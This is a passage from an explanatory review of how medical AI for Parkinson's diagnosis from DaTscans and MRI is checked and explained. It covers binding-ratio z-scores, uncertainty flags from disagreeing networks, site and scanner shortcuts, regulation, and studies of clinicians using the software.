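| Dataset | AUC, full system | AUC, regression | Accuracy, full system | Accuracy, regression |
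|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | 0.974 | 0.982 | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Hospital dataset A | 0.926 | 0.924 | 82.1% | 83.4% |
| Hospital dataset B | 0.986 | 0.983 | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The researchers state that every image-based method did significantly better than the regression on dataset A, but this is hard to reconcile with their own averages, in which the regression was slightly more accurate than the full system. On these figures, a hospital would gain little from the network.

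The regression is not perfectly transparent either. For the two hospital datasets it used 14 measurements, several of which overlap, such as the ratio for the whole striatum and the ratios for its parts. When measurements overlap, different weights can give the same answer, so a doctor shouldn't read much into any single weight. But she can check whether each measurement is normal for her patient's age.

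### Comparing the ratio with healthy people

*Same same but different*, a comparison of DaTscans from two types of detector, describes how GE HealthCare's DaTQUANT software does this. The software aligns the scan with a standard brain, places regions over the caudate, the putamen and the background area, and calculates the binding ratios. It then compares each ratio with those of a reference group:

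*z* = (patient's ratio − mean ratio in the reference group) ÷ standard deviation in the reference group

A *z*-score of 0 is average, and a score of −2 means the ratio is two standard deviations below average. Suppose that healthy people average 2.0 at age 50 and 1.8 at age 70, with a standard deviation of 0.3 at both ages. A 70-year-old with a ratio of 1.35 has a *z*-score of −1.5 compared with healthy people his own age, but −2.2 compared with healthy 50-year-olds. If the doctor treats anything below −2 as abnormal, comparing him with 50-year-olds would make his scan look abnormal even though it is within the normal range for his age.

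The camera and the reconstruction software can distort the comparison in the same way. Kim (2026), in *Equivocal Dopamine Transporter Imaging*, a review of borderline scans, repeats the guideline's warning that no cut-off works everywhere. *Multicenter Semiquantitative Evaluation of 123I-FP-CIT Brain SPECT* offers some evidence to the contrary. A single putamen cut-off of 1.53 identified patients at several hospitals with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 89%, and the hospitals did not differ significantly. The shared cut-off worked because the researchers had first removed much of the difference between hospitals by correcting every ratio for age and, using scans of a phantom (a model head containing known amounts of radioactivity), for the camera.

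Most hospitals use the reference group that comes with the software. Kim recommends that they standardize their scanning protocol, check that the reference group resembles their own patients and equipment, and then run the software on local scans that look normal. Those scans should have an average *z*-score of about 0, with no remaining trend with age. If they don't, the hospital should adjust its thresholds. It should also test the software on clearly normal and clearly abnormal scans, and repeat the checks whenever the camera or the software changes. These checks are a small-scale external validation that a nuclear medicine department can do without knowing anything about neural networks.

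### What the numbers add to a reader's eyes

*Diagnostic Performance of the Visual Reading of 123I-Ioflupane SPECT Images* (Booij, Dubroff and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such measurements help inexperienced readers. Five nuclear medicine physicians, each of whom had read only 5 to 50 DaTscans before, read 304 scans of patients with movement disorders or dementia. They read every scan twice, at least a month apart, once by eye alone and once with DaTQUANT's measurements. The reference standard was the clinical diagnosis after at least a year.

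The measurements barely changed readers' accuracy. Average sensitivity was 80.1% without them and 80.2% with them, and specificity rose from 87.9% to 89.9%, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had designed the study only to show that the measurements did not lower readers' performance by more than ten percentage points.

The researchers put more emphasis on another comparison. Physicians who had the measurements in their first session were 85.8% accurate, compared with 79.2% for those who began without them. They conclude that the measurements brought beginners up to the level of the experienced readers in the original trials, who scored 83.3% to 87.2%. However, this compares three physicians with two others, so one weak reader in the group of two could account for much of the gap. The measurements may also have taught the first group what to look for, which would have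 helped them in both sessions. Five readers are too few to separate these possibilities.

The measurements made readers more consistent with one another. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 between pairs of readers without the measurements and from 0.86 to 0.97 with them. The share of scans that met the study's criteria for being difficult fell from 12.2% to 7.9%. Readers who found a scan difficult tended to call it abnormal, and they seemed to make this mistake less often with the measurements. If patients benefit, it is probably because fewer people with unclear but healthy scans are diagnosed with a degenerative disease.

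Readers' confidence rose slightly in Booij and colleagues' study, from 4.25 to 4.37 on a five-point scale, although accuracy hardly changed. Booij and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements may just have confirmed what readers already thought. Söderlund and colleagues (2013), in *Value of semiquantitative analysis for clinical reporting*, found a larger effect of the same kind. Their readers considered 30 striata difficult to interpret by eye and none difficult once they had the measurements. Those readers may have been too sure of themselves, since experts consider 5% to 10% of clinical DaTscans inconclusive. A more experienced reader in that study relied less on the measurements than the others.

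Experienced readers may gain little from automatic software on ordinary scans. In *Visual and Semiquantitative Accuracy in Clinical Baseline 123I-Ioflupane SPECT/CT Imaging* (2019), an experienced reader and fully automatic software disagreed on 25 of 382 scans. The reader matched neurologists' later diagnoses in 87.7% of cases and the software in 86.2%, which is no real difference. The reader attributed most of the disagreements to the software misplacing its regions.

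Borderline scans are more interesting. Albert, Unterrainer and colleagues (2016), in *Implementation of the European multicentre database of healthy controls*, went back to 101 patients in Munich whose scans had been inconclusive. They reconstructed the images with newer software and compared the ratios with a European reference group, corrected for age and camera. Follow-up diagnoses were available for 62 patients, of whom 11 had a parkinsonian syndrome. In 48 of the 62, the new measurement and the new visual reading agreed, and together they were right in 45. All three errors were patients whose disease both had missed. (Calling all 62 patients healthy would have been right 82% of the time, so the gain is smaller than it looks.)

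A normal measurement helped to rule out disease when a scan looked abnormal or unclear. But of five patients with low measurements and normal-looking scans, four turned out not to have a parkinsonian syndrome, so a doctor would usually be right to trust the visual reading in such cases.

Kim advises against always favouring one method and suggests looking for the cause of the disagreement. If the scan looks abnormal but the numbers are normal, averaging over a larger region may have hidden a small deficit at the rear of the putamen. If the numbers are low but the comma shapes on the scan look intact, the cause may be a reference group of the wrong age, a misplaced measurement region or a drug that competes with the tracer. The doctor should check whether the visual reading and the software measurements show the same defect in the same place.

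A clinician can also check a network's diagnosis against the binding ratios measured from the same scan. If the network classifies the scan as normal but the *z*-score of the left putamen is −3, at least one of them is wrong, and she knows to re-examine that region. A relevance map can't reveal such a conflict because it comes from the network itself. The check is less reliable when movement has blurred the scan or bupropion has altered it, because both the network and the measurement are affected. It is also less informative when the network already uses the ratios as an input.

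### Why a network's own confidence is a poor warning

A network could also alert the doctor when its diagnosis is uncertain. The simplest way would be to flag any score close to the cut-off between normal and abnormal, which would catch some errors. One patient in Durand de Gevigney and colleagues' dataset A had no degenerative disease, but both the clinician and the system's best model classified the scan as abnormal. The model's output was 40.4%, just above its cut-off of 34.0%, so this rule would have flagged the scan.

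But many networks give extreme scores even when they are wrong. Othmani, Coste and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of 123I-FP-CIT SPECT Results from First Acquired Projections Using Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network in Reims to recognise normal scans from the first 30 seconds of recording, so that patients who cannot lie still might avoid a repeat scan. To miss as few patients as possible, the researchers had to classify a scan as abnormal whenever the network's "Pathological Confidence Index", which runs from 0% to 100%, exceeded 0.000018%. With that cut-off, the network caught 49 of 50 abnormal scans but also called 24 of 50 normal ones abnormal. A doctor would naturally read an index of 0.001% as normal, but the system would classify the scan as abnormal.

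The Hamburg group measured the same problem in its own networks in *Incorporating label uncertainty during the training of convolutional neural networks improves performance* (Kucerenko, Buddenkotte and colleagues, 2024). Networks trained in the usual way gave such extreme scores that the least certain 5% of scans scored anywhere from 0.036 to 0.985. A score of 0.98, which looks nearly certain, could therefore belong to one of these scans.

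### Turning disagreement into a flag

The same group had already tried to build a better warning. *Automated identification of uncertain cases in deep learning-based classification of dopamine transporter* (Budenkotte, Apostolova and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of 15 small networks in three sets of five. The first set makes the diagnosis by majority vote, and the other two only determine whether to flag it as uncertain.

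The researchers trained the second team to miss as few reduced scans as possible. They penalised missed cases more heavily, used 11 reduced scans for every normal one in training, and classified a scan as reduced if at least two of the team's five networks did. They trained the third team in the opposite way, to avoid false alarms. If the second and third teams disagree, the system flags the scan as uncertain.

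Both teams classify a scan with two clear commas as normal and one with two faint dots as reduced. When the tail of one comma is a little short, the team biased towards finding disease will tend to classify the scan as "reduced", and the team biased against it as "normal". Their disagreement flags scans near the border between the two classes, so nobody has to choose a cut-off for uncertainty.

The researchers trained all 15 networks on 1,250 scans from conventional cameras in Hamburg, then tested them on three sets of scans. Some counts in the table are calculated from the percentages the researchers reported.

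| Test scans | Accuracy before flagging | Scans flagged | Errors that the flag caught | Errors among unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 from the same Hamburg cameras | 98.0% | 21 (4.3%) | 9 of 10 | 1 of 469 (0.2%) |
| 645 from PPMI | 98.0% | 42 (6.5%) | 12 of 13 | 1 of 603 (0.2%) |
| 640 from a Hamburg camera with pinhole collimators | 94.1% | 25 (3.9%) | 20 of 38 | 18 of 615 (2.9%) |

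On the first set, the flag does what a useful explanation should do. The diagnosis is wrong for 43% of flagged scans and 0.2% of unflagged ones. Three standard warnings based on the networks' scores, including one that averaged the scores of 35 networks, caught only 40% to 80% of the errors when they flagged the same share of scans.

The system caught nine of only ten errors, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 56%. The 99.8% accuracy on unflagged scans measures only agreement with the majority of three readers. The system also missed most of the scans that people found difficult. The readers had looked at each scan at least twice, and their readings conflicted on 38 of the 490 scans, of which the system flagged only 15.

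### What a flag leaves the doctor to do

A flag marks a scan as possibly borderline, but the doctor still has to find out why. Budenkotte and colleagues suggest checking an MRI for damage that could explain the pattern and, if the scan remains inconclusive, repeating it after 6 to 12 months. They cite a study in which about 70% of inconclusive scans were followed by a clearly normal one, which suggests that head movement blurred many of the first scans. In about 20%, the loss had clearly progressed. Waiting is uncomfortable for the patient but better than a false diagnosis of a lifelong disease.

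The Hamburg group's newer system, which grades separate parts of the striatum, could make the warning more specific. It could flag a scan because the caudate looks weaker than the putamen, or because one striatum doesn't show up while the other looks normal. Either pattern may come from a stroke, so the doctor would know to order an MRI. The group recommends using this system alongside the ordinary network.

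Kucerenko and colleagues tried to improve the scores themselves by including readers' disagreements in the training labels. Three readers had classified 1,740 scans and disagreed on 83 of them. Researchers normally train a network on the majority vote, which labels a scan "reduced" even if one of the three readers called it normal. The group compared this with training on one reader's vote, chosen at random each time the scan was used, and with training on the average vote. If two of the three readers said "reduced", the average was two thirds.

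The networks trained on the majority vote had to set aside 2.8% of the Hamburg test scans as inconclusive to reach 98% balanced accuracy on the rest. Training on a random vote lowered this to 1.9%, and training on the average vote to 1.2%. A hospital that reads 1,000 scans a year would have 12 inconclusive scans with the average vote instead of 28 with the majority vote. Overall accuracy did not fall, but most of the differences between the three methods were small enough to be due to chance.

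A network trained this way can flag uncertain scans only as reliably as the readers it learned from. *No impact of attenuation and scatter correction on the interpretation* (Schiebler, Apostolova and colleagues, 2023) reports that two of the three readers had each read at least 2,000 DaTscans, while the third had no experience before the study's training sessions. Some of the 83 disagreements may therefore reflect a beginner's mistakes rather than ambiguous scans. The method would probably work better with three experts, but few hospitals have three who could read 1,700 scans.

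### Other cameras and other hospitals

The flag performed worst on the pinhole camera, where a warning was most needed. This camera produces sharper images with about 50% more contrast between the striatum and the background, and the researchers left out two standard corrections to make the images still more different. The network missed 37 reduced scans and misclassified only one normal scan as reduced, probably because the higher contrast made a faded putamen look bright enough to be normal. The flag caught just over half of these errors. All 15 networks had learned from images taken with the same older cameras, so they could all make the same errors, which a flag based on disagreement can't detect.

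Budenkotte and colleagues still call the flag useful on these scans. It did catch 20 errors, but a doctor who trusted every unflagged answer would have accepted the other 18. She could not have predicted this from the results on PPMI, because the network did as well on those scans as on scans from its own cameras, even though they came from many other hospitals. PPMI's participants are also easier to classify than a clinic's patients, so a good external result may mean only that the test was easy.

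The AUCs reported by Durand de Gevigney and colleagues need similar caution, because none comes from a hospital that was new to the network. For each dataset, they trained the network on the other two and then continued training on three fifths of the scans from the dataset itself. The AUCs therefore show how well the system works after a hospital has supplied its own labelled scans, but they don't show how well it would work if the hospital installed it without this extra training.

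Dataset A was the smallest, with 228 scans, and came from a general-purpose camera. The researchers think its size and poorer image quality explain the lower result. With so few scans, the 95% interval for the AUC is wide, from 0.820 to 0.994. Training first on the other datasets raised the full system's AUC on dataset A by only 0.003, so scans from elsewhere were a poor substitute for more scans from the same hospital.

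An AUC measures only how well a network ranks people, so a hospital that chooses a network by AUC alone could also miss a badly placed cut-off. When the researchers trained the full system on dataset B alone, its AUC was 0.987, but its specificity averaged 77.1%, with an interval from 0% to 100%. In at least one of the five rounds, the system apparently classified almost everyone as ill, even though it ranked them in nearly the right order.

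Researchers can make networks less sensitive to the camera by training them on more varied images. Kucerenko and colleagues made 12 versions of each Hamburg scan, with and without the standard corrections and with different amounts of blurring. Even so, the networks trained on the majority vote set aside about 50% more pinhole scans as inconclusive than intended. Training on random votes kept the share closest to the target.

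A hospital still has to test a network on its own scans, and a small test leaves the error rate uncertain. If a network makes 4 errors on 100 local scans, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. That range includes both the 2% error rate on the original Hamburg cameras and the 6% rate on the pinhole camera. The hospital would need several hundred scans with reliable diagnoses, including some from patients with strokes and atypical parkinsonism. The Hamburg group has published the code and trained weights of its flagging system, so a department with archived scans could start by testing that system.

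### What regulators require and what the software shows

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk. Article 13 requires the maker to design such a system so that users can interpret its output, and to provide instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can override the system and are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, and neither article prescribes a particular kind of explanation. A maker could largely meet these duties with good test results, a list of cameras on which the network works, and a flag for doubtful scans.

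In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Adding a relevance map to a DaTscan network would therefore not exempt it from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Babic and colleagues, a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved by 2021 were black boxes, so the agency does not insist on explanations.

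DaTQUANT, the software that Booij and colleagues tested, measures the scan and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. *Optimal DaTQUANT Thresholds for Diagnostic Accuracy of Dementia with Lewy Bodies* describes version 2.0 as FDA-approved. For such software, that usually means clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance does not establish that the measurements improve diagnosis, and the reader studies do not settle whether they do so for clear scans.

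In the version that Booij and colleagues used, the doctor sees the binding ratio of each caudate and of the front and rear of each putamen, a comparison with healthy people of the same age, the difference between sides, and the ratio of putamen to caudate. She also sees the central slices with the measured regions drawn over them. This overlay gives a limited explanation of the numbers, and it can reveal one of the most common causes of error, a misplaced region. If the outline of the putamen lies partly outside the bright area, she can see why the ratio is low and disregard it.

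## Explaining MRI decisions when the disease is hard to see

A doctor can check a network's diagnosis from a DaTscan by looking for a faded putamen. Routine MRI rarely allows this check in early Parkinson's disease. The dopamine cells that die are in the substantia nigra, a small structure in the midbrain. According to *Explainable 3D CNNs link regional and network level disruption*, T1-weighted MRI, the standard sequence for showing brain anatomy, cannot reliably measure the resulting shrinkage.

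A network might still find patterns in these scans that are too faint for people to see. That would make it valuable but hard to check, because a doctor couldn't confirm its answers or catch its errors by looking at the scan.

### MRI signs that a reader can check

Some specialised MRI sequences do show the substantia nigra, and *Machine learning models for diagnosis and prognosis of Parkinson's disease* describes two signs visible on them. On high-resolution, iron-sensitive 3-tesla scans, a healthy substantia nigra contains a small bright pocket, nigrosome-1, which together with the dark bands around it looks like a swallow's tail. In Parkinson's disease, the pocket tends to darken and the tail disappears. Neuromelanin-sensitive MRI detects a pigment in dopamine cells that is lost when they die, so the substantia nigra fades much as the putamen does on a DaTscan.

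Welton and colleagues (2024) tested two networks built around nigrosome-1, and *An Explainable Approach to Parkinson’s Diagnosis Using the Contrastive Explanation Method* (2025) summarises their results. The network that detects an abnormal shape reached an AUC of 0.92, and the one that detects a change in volume reached 0.90. A marker computed from iron and neuromelanin measurements did slightly better, at 0.94.

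Neither network came with a relevance map, but a doctor may not need one. The output concerns a single structure a few millimetres across, so a neuroradiologist can check the scan for the swallow-tail sign. This requires the right MRI sequence, a reader who knows the sign, and a patient who can keep his head still enough, despite a tremor, for the structure to be visible.

### Maps of ordinary MRI scans

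Camacho, Wilms and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting macro- and micro-structural brain changes for improved Parkinson’s disease classification*, trained a network on MRI data from 1,264 people in eight studies, 611 with Parkinson's disease and 653 without. The network received each person's age, sex and six three-dimensional maps. One map was the T1 scan, and another recorded how much the software had to stretch or shrink each part of the brain to fit a standard brain. The other four came from diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. One of these shows fractional anisotropy, which is high where water moves mainly in one direction, as it does along healthy nerve fibres.

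On the 15% of people held back for testing, the full network was 80.8% accurate, with an AUC of 0.89. A network that used only fractional anisotropy, age and sex was 81.3% accurate, with an AUC of 0.86. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was 79.7% accurate using measurements of brain regions. The full network was not significantly better than either.

The researchers explained the full network with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a scan. The maps highlighted the brainstem, thalamus, amygdala, hippocampus and much of the cortex, most strongly in the fractional anisotropy data. Camacho and colleagues consider this clinically reasonable because earlier studies found changes in the same regions. But Parkinson's disease eventually affects so much of the brain that a researcher could find support in the literature for almost any map. Hardly any highlighted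 region would look suspicious on an MRI scan, whereas a map centred outside the striatum would on a DaTscan.

The researchers made maps only for people whom the network had classified correctly. Its accuracy implies that it misclassified about 36 people in the test set, and the paper doesn't show whether their maps would look different. Diffusion counted for more in early patients and anatomy for more in later ones, which fits the theory that microscopic damage comes first. However, the early patients were those from PPMI and the later ones were from the other studies, so the difference could also come from how the studies made their scans. Camacho and colleagues think this is unlikely because PPMI's scans come from many centres.

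A plausible map may reveal little about a patient. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies* reports on a newer system whose maps highlighted prefrontal, temporal and cerebellar regions in 364 PPMI scans. After statistical correction, the maps did not differ significantly between the study's neuropsychiatric subtypes of Parkinson's disease. Conventional measurements of the same brains did not differ either, so there may have been few differences to detect.

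### Fluid around the brainstem

In *Deep learning classification of MRI differentiates brain changes*, Courtman, Thurston and colleagues (2024) at the University of Plymouth used T2-weighted scans from PPMI. These are routine scans on which fluid looks bright. The team trained a separate network for each group in the table, using an equal number of control scans matched to that group by age and sex.

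| Group compared with controls | Scans in the group | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, less than 1 year after diagnosis | 151 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Patients, 1 to 2 years | 122 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Patients, 2 to 4 years | 133 | 0.81 | 82% |
| Patients, more than 4 years | 98 | 0.89 | 88% |
| No disease, risk variant of the LRRK2 gene | 115 | 0.92 | 90% |
| No disease, risk variant of the GBA gene | 109 | 0.94 | 92% |

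The networks were least accurate in the first two years, when a doctor most needs help. Their true accuracy may be somewhat lower, because the researchers appear to have chosen each network's best version and cut-off using the same scans they used to measure its accuracy.

The SHAP maps highlighted the fluid around the brainstem in every comparison. In an earlier conference abstract, *Explainable deep learning based detection of Parkinson’s changes in MRI brain scans* (2023), Courtman, Thurston and colleagues had located the signal in slices through the midbrain and called it consistent with the known pathology. Extra fluid there could mean that the brainstem has shrunk, or it could come from the way the software aligned the heads and removed the skull. The researchers had reduced each scan to 32 × 32 × 16 voxels, each several millimetres long in every direction, so a doctor could not tell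 from such a map which explanation was correct.

The results for healthy people with a risk variant are the most surprising. Courtman and colleagues report that only 8% to 10% of people with the GBA variants develop Parkinson's disease, yet the network distinguished healthy carriers from controls better than it distinguished people who had been ill for years. They infer that a distinct process is under way in carriers' brains. Another possibility is that PPMI scanned the carriers and the controls at different hospitals or on different machines. Matching by age and sex would not remove such a difference, and the maps cannot show which explanation is right, because they highlight the area around the brainstem in both carriers and patients.

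### What would have to change

The contrastive explanation method explains an answer in two parts. The pertinent positive is a reduced version of the patient's data that still produces the same answer. The pertinent negative is the smallest change to the data that would reverse the answer.

Suppose a network uses only two measurements, the volumes of the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled chambers) and the brainstem, each in standard deviations from the average. It subtracts the brainstem value from the ventricle value and classifies the patient as having Parkinson's if the score is above 0. A patient with ventricles at 1.5 and a brainstem at −0.5 scores 2.0. The pertinent positive might be ventricles at 0.1 and an average brainstem, since a score of 0.1 is still enough for a Parkinson's classification. The pertinent negative might be ventricles just below 0.5 and a brainstem at 0.5, which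 would bring the score below 0.

*An Explainable Approach to Parkinson’s Diagnosis* applied the method to 39 patients and 40 controls scanned on one machine at a Turkish hospital. The network used each person's age and 16 brain volumes. The table shows the main features in the explanations for two people, again in standard deviations.

| | Person without the disease | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Network's answer | Normal (98.2%) | Parkinson's (97.7%) |
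| Pertinent positive | Hippocampus at 0.150, brainstem at 0.035 | Hippocampus at −0.156, thalamus at 0.083 |
| Pertinent negative | Caudate larger by 2.737, putamen by 2.105; ventricles from −0.375 to 0.347 | Brainstem larger by 0.895; total fluid from −0.126 to 0.463 |

An explanation of what would have changed the network's diagnosis gives a doctor something she can check, which a coloured overlay does not. If a larger brainstem would have changed the diagnosis, she can check whether the patient's brainstem is small for his age.

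The explanations are harder to accept biologically. The network would have classified the healthy person as a patient if their putamen had been much larger, although the paper's introduction says that the putamen shrinks in Parkinson's disease. Larger ventricles moved one person's classification towards "Parkinson's", while more fluid overall moved the other's towards "normal". The researchers suggest that extra fluid may protect the brain by clearing toxic proteins. A simpler explanation is that a pertinent negative shows where the network's decision boundary lies, and with 79 people in the training data, that boundary may not match the biology of the disease.

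The researchers also call the hippocampus the strongest determinant, but the values in the table are only about 0.15 standard deviations from average. The hippocampus was not among the six regions whose volumes differed significantly between the groups. A second method, LIME, counted a small brainstem as evidence for "normal" in one person and for "Parkinson's" in another. Both explanations can be true, depending on how the network combines features, but they give a doctor little to act on.

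The reported accuracy was 94.1%, from five-fold cross-validation on what the paper calls an "augmented dataset". The printed percentages fit folds of 47 or 48 records, which would total about 237, three times the number of people. The researchers say that no patient was in both the training and the validation data, but stratified cross-validation only balances the two classes. If they added the extra records before dividing the data, copies of one person's record could have ended up in both sets. *Harmonization for Parkinson’s Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification* warns that even without copies, a small dataset from one scanner can give perfect results that may not hold in larger groups.

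### How a network can learn the scanner

Combining data from many hospitals makes the dataset larger, but the network may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. Suppose hospital A mostly scans Parkinson's patients and hospital B mostly scans healthy volunteers, on a different make of scanner. A network trained on their scans can label most of them correctly from the make of scanner alone, and its diagnoses would then be unreliable at other hospitals.

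| Hospital | Patients | Controls | Network's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in training) | 90 | 10 | "Parkinson's" for everyone | 90 of 100 |
| B (in training) | 10 | 90 | "Healthy" for everyone | 90 of 100 |
| C (new, same scanner as A) | 50 | 50 | "Parkinson's" for everyone | 50 of 100 |
| D (new, same scanner as B) | 50 | 50 | "Healthy" for everyone | 50 of 100 |

The network's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 90% at hospitals A and B combined. Testing it on other people from those hospitals would give similar figures. At C and D it does no better than chance.

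Real datasets can be almost as lopsided. Of the eight studies that Camacho and colleagues combined, one contributed 285 controls and no patients, and another contributed 65 patients and no controls. Guessing the more common diagnosis in each person's study, without looking at the scan, would be right for 1,046 of the 1,264 people, or 82.8%, which is slightly better than the network. This does not prove that the network used the study as a shortcut, and the researchers tried to prevent it from doing so by giving more weight to under-represented groups in training. But weighting cannot balance a study that has no patients, and by their formula, PPMI's patients still outweighed its controls by about 2.4 to 1, compared with 3.5 to 1 before.

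*A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* made this comparison for two other conditions. For ADHD, a model given only the site was 66.0% accurate, compared with 67.4% for the model that used MRI. The gap was wider for autism, with 55.0% for the site-only model and 64.3% for the MRI model.

### Is the site in the scan, and does the network use it?

In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms, Camacho and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify the site where each scan was made. They used 1,880 T1 scans from 41 sites, collected for classifying Parkinson's disease. The network identified the correct site for 85% of the test scans. Accuracy was still 85% after a common correction that matches the brightness values of every scan to a reference. When the researchers removed brightness and kept only the maps of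 stretching and shrinking, accuracy was 54%. As a control, they randomly divided the scans into ten artificial sites, and accuracy fell to about 10%, as expected from guessing.

They also made relevance maps for the site networks. For the network that saw only stretching and shrinking, the maps highlighted the ventricles and the grooves of the cortex, which change with age and are hard for software to align. The Turkish researchers treat enlarged ventricles as a sign of Parkinson's disease. A doctor who saw such a map next to the word "Parkinson's" would probably find it convincing, although the network had learned only to tell hospitals apart.

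Souza and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment did not show a Parkinson's network using the site. A second experiment came closer to showing that. In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues started with a network that was 74% accurate at detecting the disease in the same kind of data. They replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict the site, the scanner model or the person's sex from the existing latent vector, and kept the other layers fixed. Nobody had given the original network this information in training. The new layers identified which of 41 sites a scan came from with 71% accuracy, which of 19 scanner models with 79%, and the person's sex with 75%. The result for sex is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "male" would have been right for 65% of the test scans.

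The team then estimated how much of the link between a person's true and predicted diagnosis passed through the site. The direct effect was 1.490 and the indirect effect, through the site that the new layer identified, was 1.499, so the site accounted for about half of the total. For the scanner, the direct effect was 2.003 and the indirect effect was 0.728, so the scanner accounted for about a quarter. The model could not use sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis because the proportion of men was about the same among patients and controls.

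This is good evidence that the latent vector encodes the site, but weaker evidence that the network relied on it. Scanners affect the whole image, so a network trained for an unrelated task might encode the site equally well. Sites also differ in how ill their patients are. A network that had learned to recognize the disease would probably give advanced patients higher scores, and the analysis could mistake this for an effect of the site.

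When each site contributes equal numbers of patients and controls, a network cannot use the site to guess the diagnosis. In *Multi-Center 3D CNN for Parkinson's disease diagnosis and prognosis*, Basaia, Sarasso and colleagues balanced mild-disease patients and controls this way across three cohorts with different scanners, and accuracy was 64%. This must be partly because mild disease is harder to detect, but even for moderate-to-severe disease, with all scans from one machine, their network reached only 74% in a test on about a dozen people.

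### What the explanations would show at hospital C

Suppose a man with essential tremor has a scan at hospital C, and the network from the invented example outputs "Parkinson's" based on which scanner was used. A relevance map could highlight the edges of his brainstem and ventricles, because scanners differ in the contrast they produce between tissues. The doctor would then see highlights on some of the structures expected to matter in Parkinson's.

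A matched exemplar would probably be a scan of a Parkinson's patient from hospital A. The two scans would look alike because the same type of machine made them, and the experts' notes would be correct for the exemplar patient. A prototype could mislead the clinician in the same way, as the compression marks did in Hoffmann and colleagues' bird photographs. In both cases the images really would be similar, but she couldn't judge whether the similarity matters because she couldn't see the disease in them.

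A contrastive explanation might be that the man's brainstem would have to be larger for the network to classify him as healthy. But scanners and imaging protocols can shift measured brain volumes. If they made his brainstem appear too small, measuring it again on the same scan would give the same low value. The clinician could detect the problem only by comparing him with healthy people scanned on the same machine, as Kim recommends for binding ratios.

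### Checks that would reveal the shortcut

Researchers have to look beyond the individual scan, most directly by training the network on all hospitals but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital. For this to work, the hospital left out must have both patients and controls, and its scanner should not be one that the network already associates with a diagnosis.

Researchers can also report accuracy separately for patients and controls at each site. In the invented example, the network misclassifies all ten of hospital A's controls, which readers couldn't tell from the overall accuracy of 90%. The accuracy of guessing from the site alone, like the 82.8% calculated above, takes a few minutes to work out from a table of participants and shows how much of the network's accuracy the site could explain. Correcting the scans for differences between scanners is worth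 trying, but in the experiment with 41 sites, the site was just as easy to recognise after a simple correction.

Showing each exemplar's scanner and hospital would also help, but only to a limited extent. If hospital A supplied most of the Parkinson's patients, a patient from A would usually match another patient from A even if the network had learned only the disease. Matches for healthy controls are more informative. A network that had learned the disease would match a control from A mainly with other controls, nine in ten of whom come from B. If it keeps matching A's controls with A's patients, it is probably matching scans by scanner rather than by disease. This check requires knowing the diagnoses, so researchers can run it before a hospital buys the system, but a doctor can't use it for an undiagnosed patient.

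She could instead ask the software for the closest matches from other scanners. If the five closest scans from her own type of machine all come from patients and the five closest from other machines come mostly from healthy people, the network's answer depends on the machine, and she should not use it for this patient. A hospital could also check for this dependence by scanning a few volunteers on two machines in the same week. The network should give each volunteer the same diagnosis both times, since their brains will not have changed.

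## What clinicians do with example-based explanations

A doctor using a diagnostic network sees one patient's scan, the network's answer and perhaps an explanation. Supporters of showing doctors similar cases or prototypes expect them to decide better with these examples than with the answer alone, since doctors learn much of their work from cases. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians the answer alone for some readings and the answer with examples for others. Some of the answers must be wrong for the test to show whether examples help clinicians notice errors.

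### No such test on Parkinson's scans

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on DaTscans or on MRI scans for Parkinson's disease. Jalloul and colleagues found that research on DaTscans mainly used AI to sort scans into normal and reduced, grade parts of the striatum, and flag uncertain scans. The evidence on example-based explanations therefore comes from studies of ultrasound, X-rays and recordings of brain activity.

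The closest study in Parkinson's disease tested an AI's answers but not its explanations. Wallert, Beudel and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and reliability of susceptibility map-weighted imaging*, asked four radiologists to look for nigrosome-1, the bright pocket in the substantia nigra, on specialised MRI scans of 180 patients. The patients' neurologists had been unsure of the diagnosis and ordered a DaTscan. The radiologists read all the scans first alone, then with software that classified nigrosome-1 as normal or abnormal, outlined it and measured its volume.

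Average accuracy rose from 79.5% to 87.0%, but the four radiologists changed in different ways. The counts below leave out scans that a radiologist rated as unclear.

| Radiologist | Patients missed, alone | Patients missed, with software | False alarms, alone | False alarms, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 18 | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 26 | 15 |
| 3 | 22 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 43 | 8 |

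The fourth radiologist, who had called more than half of the healthy scans abnormal, gained the most. The second radiologist raised 11 fewer false alarms but missed six more patients. With the software, all four were between 85.7% and 90.6% accurate, and the software alone was 86.0% accurate. They also agreed with one another more (kappa rose from 0.65 to 0.86), as they would if they were all following the software, right or wrong.

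The totals do not show how often a radiologist gave up a correct reading because the software disagreed. The outline's effect is also unknown, because the radiologists never saw the classification without it. They always read without the software first and then with it, with no set interval between readings, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

### Ten clinicians and 65 ultrasound images

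In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) separated the model's answer from its explanation. At the University of Oxford, they asked nine sonographers (specialists who perform ultrasound scans) and one trainee obstetrician to use an image of a fetus's head to estimate how many weeks the pregnancy had lasted.

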